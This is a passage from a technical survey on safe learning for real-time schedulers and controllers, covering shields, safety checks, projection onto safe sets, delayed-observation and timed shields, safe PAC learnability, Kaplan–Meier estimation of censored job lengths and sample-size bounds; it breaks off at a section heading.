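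Even deciding exactly whether the remaining hard work still fits is impractical under these conditions. The study illustrates this with a much simpler case, in which two identical processors have 10 units of time each and three jobs need 6 units each. The jobs need 18 units in total and 20 are available, but neither processor has time for two jobs, so one is always left over.

The study therefore doesn't try to find all safe actions. Before the system starts, a program builds a single reference schedule for the hard jobs alone, in which every piece takes its worst-case time and every job meets its deadline. While the system runs, a learned scheduler proposes a plan for the next few milliseconds that mixes hard and soft work. A check then compares the plan with the reference schedule at a cut, a moment for each accelerator at which no hard piece is in progress in either schedule. It accepts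 the plan if four conditions hold:

1. The hard part of the plan is valid: each piece runs on a suitable accelerator, no two pieces overlap on the same one, and no piece starts before the pieces it depends on have finished.
2. Any final piece of a hard job that the plan completes is finished by the job's deadline.
3. The plan completes every hard piece that the reference schedule would have completed by the cut.
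4. If a piece in the plan has a successor that is still to come, it finishes before the reference schedule starts that successor.

If the plan passes, the system can always finish safely by returning to the reference schedule after the cut and skipping whatever it has already done. The third condition ensures that no overdue work is left, and the fourth ensures that no remaining piece has to wait for its inputs. Every accepted plan allows this return, so the same argument applies at every later check.

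If the plan fails, the system discards its soft work and follows the reference schedule for that stretch. It then reserves the full worst-case time for each hard piece, even if the piece finishes early.

The check can reject safe plans. In the two-task example, suppose the reference schedule runs the hard job in the first tick and the check looks one tick ahead. A plan that starts with the soft job is safe but fails the third condition. The same plan passes if the reference schedule runs the hard job in the second tick. Placing hard work late in the reference schedule can therefore help, and the study includes an optional step that shifts this work as late as the deadlines allow. In practice, the choice of reference schedule made little difference. Across 20 alternatives, the share of soft deadlines met stayed between 80.4% and 81.9%.

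No hard job missed its deadline in any certified experiment. The study's guarantee comes from the proof, and this result serves only to confirm that the program follows the rules. With soft requests arriving every 40 milliseconds on average, the system met 98.3% of the soft deadlines. With requests every 10 milliseconds, it met 81.4%, while the best competing scheduler under the same safety check met 59.5%.

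Without the check, the scheduler met 99.8% of hard deadlines, because its training had penalized misses heavily, and the same 81.4% of soft ones. The check prevented the remaining two misses in a thousand with practically no effect on the soft jobs, because the learned scheduler rarely produced an unacceptable plan. The study describes its fallback rate as very low. A scheduler that often failed the check would spend much of its time on the reference schedule and lose its soft work each time.

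The check is fast because its running time grows only linearly with the number of hard pieces. It works with any scheduler, learned or not, and the study applied it to several older schedulers. But hard jobs must arrive at fixed, known intervals, because otherwise there is no fixed reference schedule to return to. For example, the method does not directly handle a task whose next job may arrive after either 3 or 6 ticks.

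### Moving an action to the nearest safe one

Some controllers choose a quantity instead of picking from a list. In *Real-Time Hard Peak Age-of-Information Safety with No-Regret Learning* (July 2026), several sensors share a wireless link, and in each time slot the controller decides what fraction of the link each transmitter gets. The age of a sensor's information is the time since the controller's last fresh reading, and it must never exceed a deadline $D$. If $A$ is the current age and $r$ the fraction by which the new transmissions refresh it, the next age is

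$$A' = 1+(1-r)A .$$

The deadline is met exactly when

$$r\ \ge\ \frac{A+1-D}{A}.$$

A sensor with an age of 6 and a deadline of 6 needs a refresh of at least 1/6, while one with an age of 3 and a deadline of 7 needs none yet. Because the refresh depends linearly on how the controller divides the link, each deadline puts a linear constraint on the allocation. The allocations that satisfy all these constraints form the safe set for that slot.

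A learning algorithm proposes an allocation, and if it is unsafe, the controller moves it to the closest point in the safe set, an operation called projection. Suppose the two sensors above have perfect, independent links, and the learner proposes to give them 10% and 90% of the time. The projection changes this to 16.7% and 83.3%. The controller solves one small optimization problem per slot and needs no table of states.

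The study tested the method on a simulated channel with four sensors, designed to draw learners away from the safe allocation. Over ten random seeds of 1,000 slots each, the projected controller missed no deadline. The same learning rule without the projection missed a deadline in 41.3% of slots. Serving the sensors in turn missed in 63.6%, and always serving the one nearest its deadline missed in 64.0%, so the idea behind earliest deadline first gave no protection here. A method that tracks total violations and corrects for them later missed in only 1.65%. It also had by far the lowest total weighted age (lower is better), at 7,950 against 20,075 for the projected controller. On this channel, removing the last 1.65% of misses raised the total weighted age to about two and a half times as much.

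The zero holds for a fluid model, in which the link can serve several sensors at once in any proportion, but real packets go out one at a time. The study gives a counterexample with two sensors that both have an age of 2 and a deadline of 2. If each gets half the link, both ages stay at 2. If the controller has to send a whole packet from one of them, the other's age rises to 3 and it misses its deadline, whatever the safety margin. When the refresh rates are the probabilities that a packet arrives, the guarantee covers only the expected age. Strict safety then requires an allocation that works for every possible outcome, as in the safety game.

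The method also assumes that the safe set is never empty, but the controller's own earlier choices can empty it. Suppose two sensors each have an age of 1 and a deadline of 2. In the first slot, every allocation is safe. If the controller gives the whole link to sensor 1, sensor 2 reaches an age of 2. If sensor 2's connection then fails in the next slot, its age rises to 3 whatever the controller does. Had the controller served sensor 2 first, both sensors would have met their deadlines in both slots. The projection checks only one slot ahead, so it treats both allocations as safe. A safety game that includes the failure as a possibility rules out giving the whole link to sensor 1. If the safe set is empty, the study suggests raising an alarm and minimizing the largest excess, but the guarantee no longer applies.

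Projection tends to place actions on the boundary of the safe set, where a small error can make them unsafe. In a separate test with a tight channel, random errors of size 0.005 in the executed allocation raised the miss rate to 47%. Keeping the ages below their deadlines by a margin proportional to the error brought the miss rate back to zero.

### When observations arrive late

All the methods so far assume that the controller knows the current state, but because of sensor and network delays it often knows only an earlier one. *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues, 2023) extends the safety game to this case. If information arrives up to $\delta$ steps late, the shield must permit only actions that are safe in every state the system could have reached since the last observation.

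A two-task scheduling example shows how delayed observation removes safe actions. Suppose the hard job needs 1 or 2 ticks, both jobs are due at time 2, and the scheduler learns only after a one-tick delay whether a job has finished. It must run the hard job first. At time 1 it cannot tell whether the hard job has finished or needs the second tick, so the only safe choice is to give that tick to the hard job. The soft job therefore misses its deadline in every round. Without the delay, it would be on time whenever both jobs needed only 1 tick.

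When observations arrive late, the shield must also store its last $\delta$ actions. Suppose the hard job needs up to 2 ticks and is due at time 3, and at time 1 the latest observation still shows both jobs as new. If the scheduler spent the first tick on the soft job, it must now run the hard job. If it ran the hard job first, it has a tick to spare and may do something else. A table that depends only on the last observed state cannot give the right answer in both cases, because the observation is the same.

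In the worst case, the computation grows exponentially with the delay. To limit this, the method first solves the game without a delay and then adds one step at a time. If no strategy can guarantee safety from a state with a delay of one step, none can with a delay of two, so the program can discard that state before adding the second step.

Cano Córdoba and colleagues tested the shields in a driving simulator and a grid world where a robot collects treasures while avoiding a child who chases it. In the driving tests, each step of delay lasted half a second.

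| Delay in steps | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treasures collected in 2,000 steps (grid world) | 42.5 | 34.3 | 31.5 | 26.8 |
| Shield interventions in 2,000 steps (grid world) | 90.9 | 107.5 | 114.1 | 122.0 |
| Seconds to compute the shield (car and pedestrian) | 0.8 | 9 | 34 | 119 |

With a delay of three steps, the robot collected 37% fewer treasures because it had to stay farther from the child's last known position. This figure is for shields that replace an unsafe action with one that leads as far as possible from any unsafe state. In the driving simulator, the car braked earlier as the delay grew and never violated the safety rule.

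However, the pedestrian tests occasionally reached states where the shield permitted no action. The game represents position and speed in coarse steps, and the rounding errors carried the simulated car outside the region that the calculation covers. The proof therefore did not guarantee the safe record in those moments. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, applied both these shields and probabilistic ones, which tolerate a small chance of a violation, to simulated vehicles.

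### Time without ticks

Processor time can be counted in ticks, but a vehicle or a valve can act at any instant, so modelling it requires real-valued clocks. The model then has infinitely many states, and a program cannot delete them one by one. Bloem, Jensen and colleagues (2020), in *It's Time to Play Safe*, solve the safety game for such systems by grouping states into zones and handling each zone as a unit. A zone contains all clock readings that satisfy a few inequalities, for example that one clock shows between 1 and 5 and another between 2 and 5.

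Waiting can now be an unsafe action. Suppose a hard job needs at most 1.3 milliseconds and is due 2 milliseconds after it arrives, with no other hard job present. The scheduler can safely leave it waiting for up to 0.7 milliseconds, after which any further wait could lead to a missed deadline. A shield placed before the system lists waiting as a safe action until that point and then removes it.

Deciding when to intervene is harder for a shield placed after the system, because it observes only the system's actions and cannot determine whether the system is about to act in time. Bloem and colleagues let it take over at the last safe instant with what they call a last-chance action. Handing control back is difficult because the shield has no access to the system's own estimate of its state. One version of the shield keeps a list of possible explanations for the error, discards those that later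 behavior contradicts, and returns control once the remaining ones agree. The number of explanations can grow exponentially, and for some systems no such shield exists.

The paper tests a shield of this second kind on a simulated platoon, in which a learned controller makes a line of cars follow a leader as closely as possible. A gap of 5 meters or less counts as unsafe. The leader chose its acceleration at random, so it rarely went from full speed to a sudden stop, and the unshielded controllers learned to rely on this. In the test runs without the shield, two-car platoons crashed 703 times and ten-car platoons 983 times, although six-car platoons never did. With the shield, platoons of every size ran without crashing.

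Controllers that trained without the shield and received it only afterwards earned more reward than those that trained with it, for example 915 against 603 with two cars. Bloem and colleagues call for more experiments before drawing conclusions from this. A system that has to learn on a real road can't use the higher-scoring method, because it could crash while training without the shield.

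## Collecting samples without breaking a constraint

A scheduler can experiment freely inside the safe region, but staying there limits what it can observe. It may have to abandon a soft job to protect a hard deadline, and then it doesn't always learn how long the job would have run.

### Which samples are free

Each task has two unknown distributions, one for the gaps between arrivals and one for running times. The scheduler can learn the gaps by recording when jobs arrive, since arrivals don't depend on what the processor is doing. It can also learn the running times of hard tasks under any safe schedule, because every such schedule finishes every hard job before its deadline. Only the running times of soft tasks need planning. In a system with 4 hard and 12 soft tasks, these account for 12 of the 32 distributions, and the scheduler can learn the other 20 under any safe schedule.

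If there are no hard tasks, the planning is simple. Busatto-Gaston and colleagues take the soft tasks one at a time and run the chosen task whenever it has a job waiting, so even its longest job finishes by the deadline. In their test with six soft tasks, the processor alternated among the tasks and the number of samples grew linearly with time. Samples of gaps between arrivals accumulated faster than those of running times, because every arrival reveals a gap but the processor can't run every job.

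When hard tasks are present, recording only the soft jobs that happen to finish produces a biased sample, because short jobs are more likely to finish than long ones. The scheduler therefore needs times when a soft job is guaranteed in advance to finish, however long it takes.

### Safe PAC learnability

A PAC guarantee ("probably approximately correct") promises that an estimate is probably close to the truth. In the scheduling model, the learner receives the deadlines and the lists of possible values, together with two numbers between 0 and 1: an error $\varepsilon$ and a failure probability $\gamma$. A class of task systems is PAC learnable if some algorithm can run any system in the class and, with probability at least $1-\gamma$, produce estimates that

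- give positive probability to exactly the right values, and
- are off by less than $\varepsilon$ for every single probability.

The class is *safely* PAC learnable if the algorithm also meets every hard deadline while it learns. The estimates may be wrong with probability $\gamma$, but the algorithm must meet the hard deadlines on every run, even when the estimates are wrong.

Learning is *efficient* if it takes at most polynomial time in the size of the task system, $1/\varepsilon$, and $1/\gamma$. Busatto-Gaston and colleagues count the ticks that pass while the scheduler waits for samples, whereas the classical definition counts only the samples. The difference matters for soft tasks because a scheduler may need only a thousand samples but have to wait a very long time for each.

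### The first condition: good for sampling

The safe region is *good for sampling* if, for every soft task, it contains a state with two properties. A new job of the task has just arrived, and the scheduler has a way to finish that job on time without endangering any hard deadline, whatever else happens. One such state per soft task is enough. The learning algorithm then has two stages:

1. Follow any safe schedule until there are enough samples for the hard tasks.
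2. For each soft task in turn, choose among the safe actions at random until the system reaches a suitable state. Then run the new job to completion and record its length. Repeat until there are enough samples.

The second stage works only if the system keeps returning to suitable states, which many systems would not do. For example, a robot that drops through a hatch may be safe below but unable to return to the room it was studying. Busatto-Gaston and colleagues prove that the scheduling model's safe region is strongly connected, which means that every state in it can be reached from every other without leaving the region.

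The proof shows that the system can always return to its starting state, in which all tasks release a job at once. Suppose one task's gaps so far, including the one now in progress, add up to 4 ticks, and another's add up to 3. If each task repeats its own sequence of gaps, both release a job at tick 12. This may be unlikely but is possible, because gaps are independent and the scheduler can't influence them. The scheduler can stay safe in the meantime, since every state in the region has a safe action. At tick 12 the hard jobs have finished and the system discards any unfinished soft job, so it is back in its starting state.

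From every state, random safe actions therefore have some chance $q>0$ of reaching a suitable state within a fixed number of ticks. The chance of failing $k$ times in a row is at most $(1-q)^k$, which goes to zero as $k$ grows, so the scheduler gets as many samples as it needs with probability 1. But $q$ can be tiny, and the wait for each sample may grow exponentially with the number of tasks, as the number of states does. The first condition ensures safe PAC learning, but not that it is efficient.

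### The second condition: good for efficient sampling

Under the stronger condition, the scheduler does not have to wait for chance to bring it to a suitable state before each sample. For each soft task, there must be a set of states from which the scheduler can meet all later deadlines of both that task and the hard tasks. The scheduler must also be able to reach this set safely from anywhere in the safe region within $K$ ticks, where $K$ is at most polynomial in the size of the task system. A safe region that meets both requirements is called *good for efficient sampling*.

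The algorithm again learns the hard tasks first. For each soft task, it then moves to the required set, which takes at most $K$ ticks, and finishes every job of that task until it has enough samples. The other soft tasks get only what is left. The total time is at most

$$T+|F|\,(T+K),\qquad T=A_{\max}\cdot m .$$

Here $|F|$ is the number of soft tasks and $A_{\max}$ is the longest possible gap between two arrivals of any task. Each distribution needs $m$ samples, where $m$ depends on $\varepsilon$, $\gamma$ and the number of possible values. Since a new job arrives at least every $A_{\max}$ ticks, $T$ ticks are enough to observe $m$ jobs. The first $T$ ticks cover all the hard tasks, because a safe schedule samples them simultaneously. Each soft task then needs up to $K$ ticks to get started and $T$ ticks to collect its samples.

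For example, suppose there are three soft tasks, the longest gap is 10 ticks, each distribution needs 1,000 samples, and $K$ is 50. Then $T$ is 10,000 and the total is at most 40,150 ticks, or about 40 seconds with millisecond ticks. (If there is at least one soft task, the first $T$ is unnecessary, because hard jobs continue to finish while the scheduler studies the soft ones.)

A program can check both conditions as soon as it has computed the safe region, in time polynomial in the region's size.

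### A system that meets only the first condition

Busatto-Gaston and colleagues give an example that shows the two conditions differ. A hard task releases a job every 4 ticks, and each job needs exactly 2 ticks. A soft task releases a job every 3 ticks, and each job needs 1 or 2 ticks with unknown probabilities. Every job is due 2 ticks after it arrives.

The second condition fails because the processor is too slow. In 12 ticks, the three hard jobs need 6 and the four soft jobs may need 8, which makes 14, so no schedule can guarantee all the soft deadlines, wherever it starts.

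Soft jobs can run only when the hard jobs leave the processor free. Each hard job needs the processor from the moment it arrives until its deadline, so the hard jobs occupy it from time 0 to 2, from 4 to 6 and from 8 to 10, and the pattern repeats every 12 ticks.

| Soft job arrives at | Due at | Ticks left by the hard jobs | Certain to finish? | Does it reveal its length? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
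| 0 | 2 | 0 | no | no |
| 3 | 5 | 1 (from 3 to 4) | no | yes |
| 6 | 8 | 2 | yes | yes |
| 9 | 11 | 1 (from 10 to 11) | no | yes |

Only the jobs that arrive at times $12n+6$ (6, 18, 30 and so on) are certain to finish. They satisfy the first condition, so the system is safely PAC learnable.

Learning is quick in this system. The scheduler gets one complete sample every 12 ticks, so 1,000 samples take 12,000 ticks, or 12 seconds with millisecond ticks. Busatto-Gaston and colleagues conclude that they can't ensure efficient learning here, but efficient learning is still possible because the second condition is sufficient but not necessary.

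The main risk is slow sampling in a larger system with many different periods, because the pattern of arrivals repeats only after the least common multiple of the periods. With periods of 3, 4, 5, 7, 11 and 13 ticks, it repeats every 60,060 ticks. If a soft job had enough room at only one point in that pattern, the scheduler would get about one sample a minute, and each further task could multiply the wait.

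The example also shows how large the bias can be if the scheduler records every soft job that finishes. Suppose a soft job needs 1 tick with probability 0.4 and 2 ticks with probability 0.6. Every 12 ticks, the jobs with at least one tick available produce an average of 1.2 completed one-tick jobs. Only the job arriving at time 6 can finish if it needs two ticks, so the average number of completed two-tick jobs is 0.6. One-tick jobs would make up two thirds of the record, although they are only 40% of all jobs. Counting only the jobs that arrive at $12n+6$ avoids this bias, because the scheduler decides to count them before it knows how long they are.

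### What an unfinished job reveals

Busatto-Gaston and colleagues count a running time only if the job finishes, which discards useful data. The following extension is derived from their model but does not appear in their paper.

In the example, a soft job needs either 1 or 2 ticks, so the scheduler can determine its length by running it for one tick. If the job is unfinished after that tick, it needs 2. The jobs arriving at times 3 and 9 are therefore as informative as the one at time 6, and the scheduler learns the length of three in every four soft jobs. It can collect 1,000 samples in 4,000 ticks instead of 12,000 without changing how it treats the hard task.

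The effect is even greater in the original two-task example. No safe schedule there can finish a soft job that needs 2 ticks, so the system fails even the first condition. Yet the scheduler finds out the length of every soft job that gets one tick, so it can learn the distribution from one sample per round.

This depends on being able to interrupt jobs. In the system with periods of 3 and 4 ticks, a processor that had to finish every job it started could not safely start the soft job that arrives at time 3. If that job took two ticks, it would still be running at time 4, when the hard job needs the processor.

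In *On Preemption and Learning in Stochastic Scheduling*, Merlis, Richard and colleagues (2022) find a similar benefit in a problem without deadlines. A machine must finish a fixed set of jobs of several types while keeping the sum of their completion times low. The average length of each type is unknown. If the machine can't pause jobs, it may start with a very long one that delays all the rest. Algorithms that can pause jobs do much better when the types differ widely in length. When lengths are exponentially distributed and their averages are known, pausing brings no benefit, so its whole value in this problem comes from learning the averages.

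### The Kaplan–Meier estimator

If a job may need 1, 2 or 3 ticks and the scheduler stops it unfinished after 1, the result shows only that the job needed more than 1. Statisticians call this a censored observation. The Kaplan–Meier estimator, published in 1958 and widely used in medicine to estimate survival times, combines censored observations with complete ones.

The idea is to study each tick of service separately. Let $n_r$ be the number of jobs that received an $r$-th tick, and let $f_r$ be the number that finished during it. The fraction $f_r/n_r$ estimates the chance that a job which has already run for $r-1$ ticks without finishing will finish in the next one. A job needs more than $s$ ticks if it fails to finish in each of the first $s$, so the estimate is

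$$\widehat{\Pr}(C>s)=\prod_{r=1}^{s}\left(1-\frac{f_r}{n_r}\right),$$

where $C$ is the length of the job. A job that the scheduler stops after one tick counts in $n_1$ and then drops out of the calculation.

Suppose soft jobs need 1, 2 or 3 ticks with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The scheduler lets 60 of 100 jobs run to the end but has to limit the other 40 to one tick. If the results match the probabilities exactly, 50 of the 100 jobs finish in their first tick. Of the 60 jobs without a limit, 30 go on to a second tick, and 18 of these finish in it. The estimated chance of needing more than 1 tick is $1-50/100=0.5$, and the chance of needing more than 2 is $0.5\times(1-18/30)=0.2$.

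| Estimate | 1 tick | 2 ticks | 3 ticks |
|---|---|---|---|
| True probabilities | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| From all finished jobs | 0.625 | 0.225 | 0.15 |
| Kaplan–Meier | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

Using only the 60 jobs without a limit would also give the right answer on average, but with less precision. A standard way to measure the precision is Greenwood's formula, which estimates the variance of the Kaplan–Meier estimate as

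$$\widehat{\Pr}(C>s)^2\,\sum_{r=1}^{s}\frac{f_r}{n_r(n_r-f_r)} .$$

The standard error for the chance of needing more than 1 tick is 0.050 with all 100 jobs and 0.065 with only the 60 uninterrupted jobs. For the chance of needing more than 2 ticks, it is 0.049 with all 100 and 0.052 with the 60. So the 40 interrupted jobs mainly improve the estimates for short lengths, which they could reveal.

Cui and Papanicolaou (2026), in *Variance-Adaptive Upper Confidence Bounds for Multi-Armed Bandits with Kaplan–Meier Survival Estimation*, use Greenwood's formula to assign patients to treatments during a trial. Earlier methods set the margin of error from the number of patients alone. Greenwood's formula also accounts for how many remained under observation at each stage, so the margin reflects how much information each treatment's patients have provided.

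### When the estimator is valid

Overgaard and Hansen (2019), in *On the assumption of independent right censoring*, compare assumptions about censoring and identify the weakest one that suffices. For independent observations from the same distribution, the Kaplan–Meier estimate converges to the truth if and only if the observed risk at each moment equals the true risk. For a scheduler, this means that the jobs it runs for an $r$-th tick must finish in that tick as often as all jobs that last that long would.

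The scheduling model meets this requirement automatically. When the scheduler decides whether to give a job another tick, its only information about the job's length is that the job is still unfinished. Its other information, such as the state of the hard tasks, is independent of the job's length, so its choice can't favor short or long jobs.

However, the learner's choices depend on what happened earlier, so the observations as a whole are not independent. In *Censored Exploration and the Dark Pool Problem*, Ganchev, Kearns and colleagues (2012) study a stock trader whose orders reveal only part of the available demand. They prove an error bound that holds even when each cut-off depends on the learner's whole history. Applied to jobs, the bound for length $s$ shrinks with the square root of $n_s$, the number of jobs that received an $s$-th tick, so jobs stopped after one tick, however many,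 give no information about the second.

The estimator can fail when the scheduler uses information that the model leaves out. Suppose the scheduler identifies three-tick jobs by their large input files and always drops them after one tick. Every job that gets a second tick then finishes in that tick. In the example above, the estimate for two-tick jobs would rise from 0.3 to 0.5 and the estimate for three-tick jobs would fall to zero, and more data would not correct these errors.

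Shared hardware can have a similar effect without any such choice. If heavy memory traffic slows hard and soft jobs at the same time, the scheduler has less time for soft jobs just when they take longest. *A survival guide for drug survival studies in dermatology* describes the same problem in medicine. Patients who respond badly to a drug are more likely to stop taking it, and also more likely to change hospitals and drop out of the data. A scheduler can reduce the risk by checking whether soft jobs take longer when the hard tasks are busy.

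Even a valid estimate covers job lengths only up to the longest service that a job has received. Suppose a hard job needs 2 ticks out of every 3, and a soft job needs 1, 2 or 3 ticks, with both due after 3. The hard job leaves only one tick, so the soft job can never get more than that. The scheduler can learn how often one tick is enough, but it can't distinguish two-tick jobs from three-tick ones. The system is therefore not safely PAC learnable, because the definition requires an accurate estimate for every length.

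This gap doesn't affect the choice of schedule. Both kinds of job miss their deadline under every safe schedule, so their relative frequency doesn't affect the mean cost. The same argument applies to any system in the model. If some safe schedule can give a soft job an $r$-th tick, random safe actions will do so repeatedly, because the safe region is strongly connected. If no safe schedule can, the chance of finishing in that tick doesn't affect the cost of any safe schedule. A scheduler can therefore eventually learn everything it needs to choose a good safe schedule, even if the system fails both sampling conditions, though this may take very long. The argument again relies on counting interrupted jobs.

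### Exploring outside the safe region

Many learning algorithms explore by occasionally trying actions that may be unsafe. In the scheduling model, every action outside the safe region has some chance of leading to a missed hard deadline, so trying even one breaks the guarantee that no run will miss a hard deadline.

Castellano and colleagues accept some damage in training because their learner has no model of the system. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, also aim for few violations during training rather than none. Their method uses a shield, but its random exploration draws from all actions, including those the shield would otherwise block.

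A scheduler with correct lists of possible values has much less to gain from such experiments. In the system with periods of 3 and 4 ticks, the only soft jobs that yield no sample are those that arrive at the same time as a hard job. Giving each of them one tick would yield a sample from every soft job and reduce the time for 1,000 samples from 4,000 ticks to 3,000, which saves one second with millisecond ticks. But the hard job needs both ticks before its deadline, so each extra sample would guarantee a missed deadline, 250 in all.

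## How many samples are enough

If a distribution has four possible values, 1,016 independent draws are enough to estimate every probability to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. But to guarantee that the resulting schedule is close to the best one, the theorem by Busatto-Gaston and colleagues requires more than 100 trillion draws in a system of moderate size.

### A bound for one distribution

Hoeffding's inequality, published in 1963, limits how far an observed frequency is likely to be from the true probability. If an outcome has probability $p$ and makes up a fraction $\hat p$ of $m$ independent draws, then

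$$\Pr(|\hat p-p|\ge\varepsilon)\ \le\ 2e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}.$$

The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities (the union bound). With $r$ outcomes, the chance that any of the estimates is off by $\varepsilon$ or more is therefore at most $2re^{-2m\varepsilon^2}$. To keep this below $\gamma$, the learner needs

$$m\ \ge\ \frac{\ln(2r/\gamma)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

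draws. For $r=4$ and $\varepsilon=\gamma=0.05$, this is $5.075/0.005$, or 1,016 after rounding up. Halving the error quadruples the number, but more outcomes or more confidence cost little. A distribution with 1,000 outcomes needs 2,120 draws, and reducing the failure probability from 0.05 to 0.0005 with four outcomes takes 1,937.

The lemma that Busatto-Gaston and colleagues use sets aside 1,016 draws for each of the four outcomes, or 4,064 in total. This is correct but wasteful, because every draw helps estimate the probability of every outcome. A job that takes two ticks is also a job that does not take one, three or four. The same 1,016 draws are therefore enough for all four estimates. These estimates depend on one another, but the union bound does not require independence. Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024), in *What Are the Odds?*, reuse draws in this way for the transitions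 of an MDP. They also point out that a distribution with two outcomes needs only one estimate, since the two errors are equal and opposite, which reduces the requirement from 877 draws to 738.

The lemma also requires every possible outcome to have a probability greater than $\varepsilon$. Any estimate within $\varepsilon$ of the true probability is then positive, so the learned model includes every possible outcome. A rare outcome can therefore require many draws. If one of the four job lengths has probability 0.01, an error of 0.05 is too large, and reducing it to 0.009 takes more than 31,000 draws.

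### Five bounds on the same data

Suppose a scheduler has recorded 1,000 complete jobs, of which 500 took one tick, 300 took two, 190 took three and 10 took four. The table shows the results of five methods for three of these lengths. The results in each row hold simultaneously with 95% confidence, so the first three methods divide the 5% failure probability equally among the four lengths.

| Method | One tick (500 jobs) | Two ticks (300 jobs) | Four ticks (10 jobs) |
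|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 0.450–0.550 | 0.250–0.350 | 0–0.060 |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0.460–0.540 | 0.264–0.338 | 0.004–0.021 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 0.435–0.565 | 0.239–0.361 | 0–0.033 |
| Total error (L1) | 0.447–0.553 | 0.247–0.353 | 0–0.063 |
| Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz | 0.457–0.543 | 0.214–0.386 | 0–0.053 |

For single probabilities, the Clopper-Pearson interval is the tightest in every column. It excludes a value of $p$ if the observed count, or a more extreme one, would be too unlikely under that value. Its advantage is greatest for rare outcomes, because their frequencies vary less and Hoeffding's inequality doesn't account for this. Even in the worst case, a frequency of one half, Clopper-Pearson needs about 640 draws to reach the accuracy that Hoeffding reaches with 1,016. The gap narrows when the failure probability must cover many estimates. On the benchmark models of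 Meggendorfer and colleagues, Hoeffding required 1.28 times as many samples as Clopper-Pearson on average.

The empirical Bernstein bound takes account of the observed variance $\hat\sigma^2$. For a failure probability $\delta$, its margin is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\hat\sigma^2\ln(3/\delta)}{m}}+\frac{7\ln(3/\delta)}{3(m-1)} .$$

The second term makes this bound worse than Hoeffding's for common outcomes, but the bound is better for the four-tick jobs. It is mainly useful for averages of low-variance quantities that take many values, where Clopper-Pearson does not apply.

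The L1 bound limits the sum of all the errors. If that sum is $\beta$, the overestimates add up to $\beta/2$, so some group of outcomes has a combined frequency that is too high by $\beta/2$. There are $2^r-2$ such groups, and applying Hoeffding's inequality to each gives a failure probability of at most $(2^r-2)e^{-m\beta^2/2}$. For the four job lengths, the L1 bound limits the total error to 0.106. It doesn't help here, because the Clopper-Pearson intervals and the requirement that probabilities sum to 1 already limit the error to about 0.10. With 50 equally common lengths, the L1 bound would limit it to 0.27, while the intervals would limit it only to about 0.7.

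The Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality bounds the error in the estimated chances of finishing within one tick, within two ticks, and so on. With $m$ samples, all these cumulative probabilities are within $\varepsilon$ of the truth except with probability at most $2e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}$, however many possible lengths there are. In this example, the margin $\varepsilon$ is 0.043. The margin doubles for the probability of a single length in the middle of the range, because that is the difference between two cumulative probabilities. But a scheduler with two ticks to spare needs only the cumulative probability that two ticks are enough. With more than about eight possible lengths, the inequality generally gives tighter bounds on cumulative probabilities than a separate Clopper-Pearson interval for each cut-off. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde,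 Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) recommends the inequality for averages.

Many textbook intervals contain the true value less often than their stated confidence level. After 1,000 jobs without an overrun, for example, the common Wald interval for the overrun probability contains only 0. Budde and colleagues found that many tools for checking probabilistic systems use such approximations and so produce wrong results more often than their stated error rate. Meggendorfer and two colleagues recommended the Wilson interval with continuity correction alongside Clopper-Pearson. The later survey by Budde and colleagues, which all three co-wrote, lists this Wilson interval as unsound because its coverage can fall slightly short for probabilities near 0 or 1.

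The measure of error also determines how the number of draws grows with the number of outcomes. If only the largest single error matters, *$\ell_p$ Testing and Learning of Discrete Distributions* (2014) gives a bound of $1/(\gamma\varepsilon^2)$ for any number of outcomes, although this is 8,000 draws in the example above. If the total error matters, *Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions* (2010) shows that the number of draws must grow in proportion to the number of outcomes. *Learning discrete distributions with infinite support* (2020) notes that no fixed number of draws is enough for every distribution with infinitely many outcomes, so the finite lists of possible values help with learning as well as with safety.

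### From tasks to transitions

A scheduler plans with the transition probabilities of the MDP, which combine the probabilities of several tasks. With $n$ tasks and two distributions per task, a transition probability is a product of up to $2n$ factors. If every factor is off by at most $\varepsilon$, Busatto-Gaston and colleagues bound the error of the product by

$$\eta=s^{2n}-(s-\varepsilon)^{2n},\qquad s=\min(1,\ \pi_{\max}+\varepsilon),$$

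where $\pi_{\max}$ is the largest probability in any of the distributions. Replacing the true factors by the estimates one at a time explains the formula. Each replacement changes the product by at most $\varepsilon$ times the other factors, so small factors dampen the error.

With three tasks and $\varepsilon=0.01$, a largest probability of 0.6 gives $s=0.61$ and an error of at most $0.61^6-0.60^6$, or about 0.005. If the largest probability is 1, the bound is $1-0.99^6$, or about 0.059, almost six times $\varepsilon$. This second bound is often too high, because a probability of 1 usually belongs to a task with only one possible value, such as a fixed period, and the scheduler reads that value from the list without error. In the original two-task example, three of the four distributions are of this kind, so an error of 0.01 in the fourth causes an error of only 0.01 in the transitions.

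The formula is too optimistic in one respect. Once a job is running, the relevant factor is the chance that it finishes in the next tick, given that it has not finished yet. Suppose jobs take 1, 2 or 3 ticks with probabilities 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, and the estimates are 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04. No estimate is off by more than 0.01, but a job that is unfinished after one tick has a 50% chance of finishing in the second, and the learned model gives 60%. The learner can avoid this by applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to the fractions $f_r/n_r$ in the Kaplan–Meier estimator, counting only the jobs that received an $r$-th tick. Only one job in ten receives a second tick in this example, so the same accuracy takes ten times as many jobs.

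Even so, learning the tasks takes far fewer samples than learning every transition separately. If each of the 32 distributions in the largest benchmark system has four outcomes, 1,709 draws from each are enough to estimate every outcome's probability to within 0.05, with 95% confidence overall. A learner that learned each state's transitions separately would have to visit each of about $10^{30}$ states many times.

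Glaubius and colleagues use the same structure for jobs that the scheduler cannot interrupt. Their model has infinitely many states, but the number of samples they need depends on the number of tasks and the longest running time, because a task's running time has the same distribution in every state.

### How accurate must the model be?

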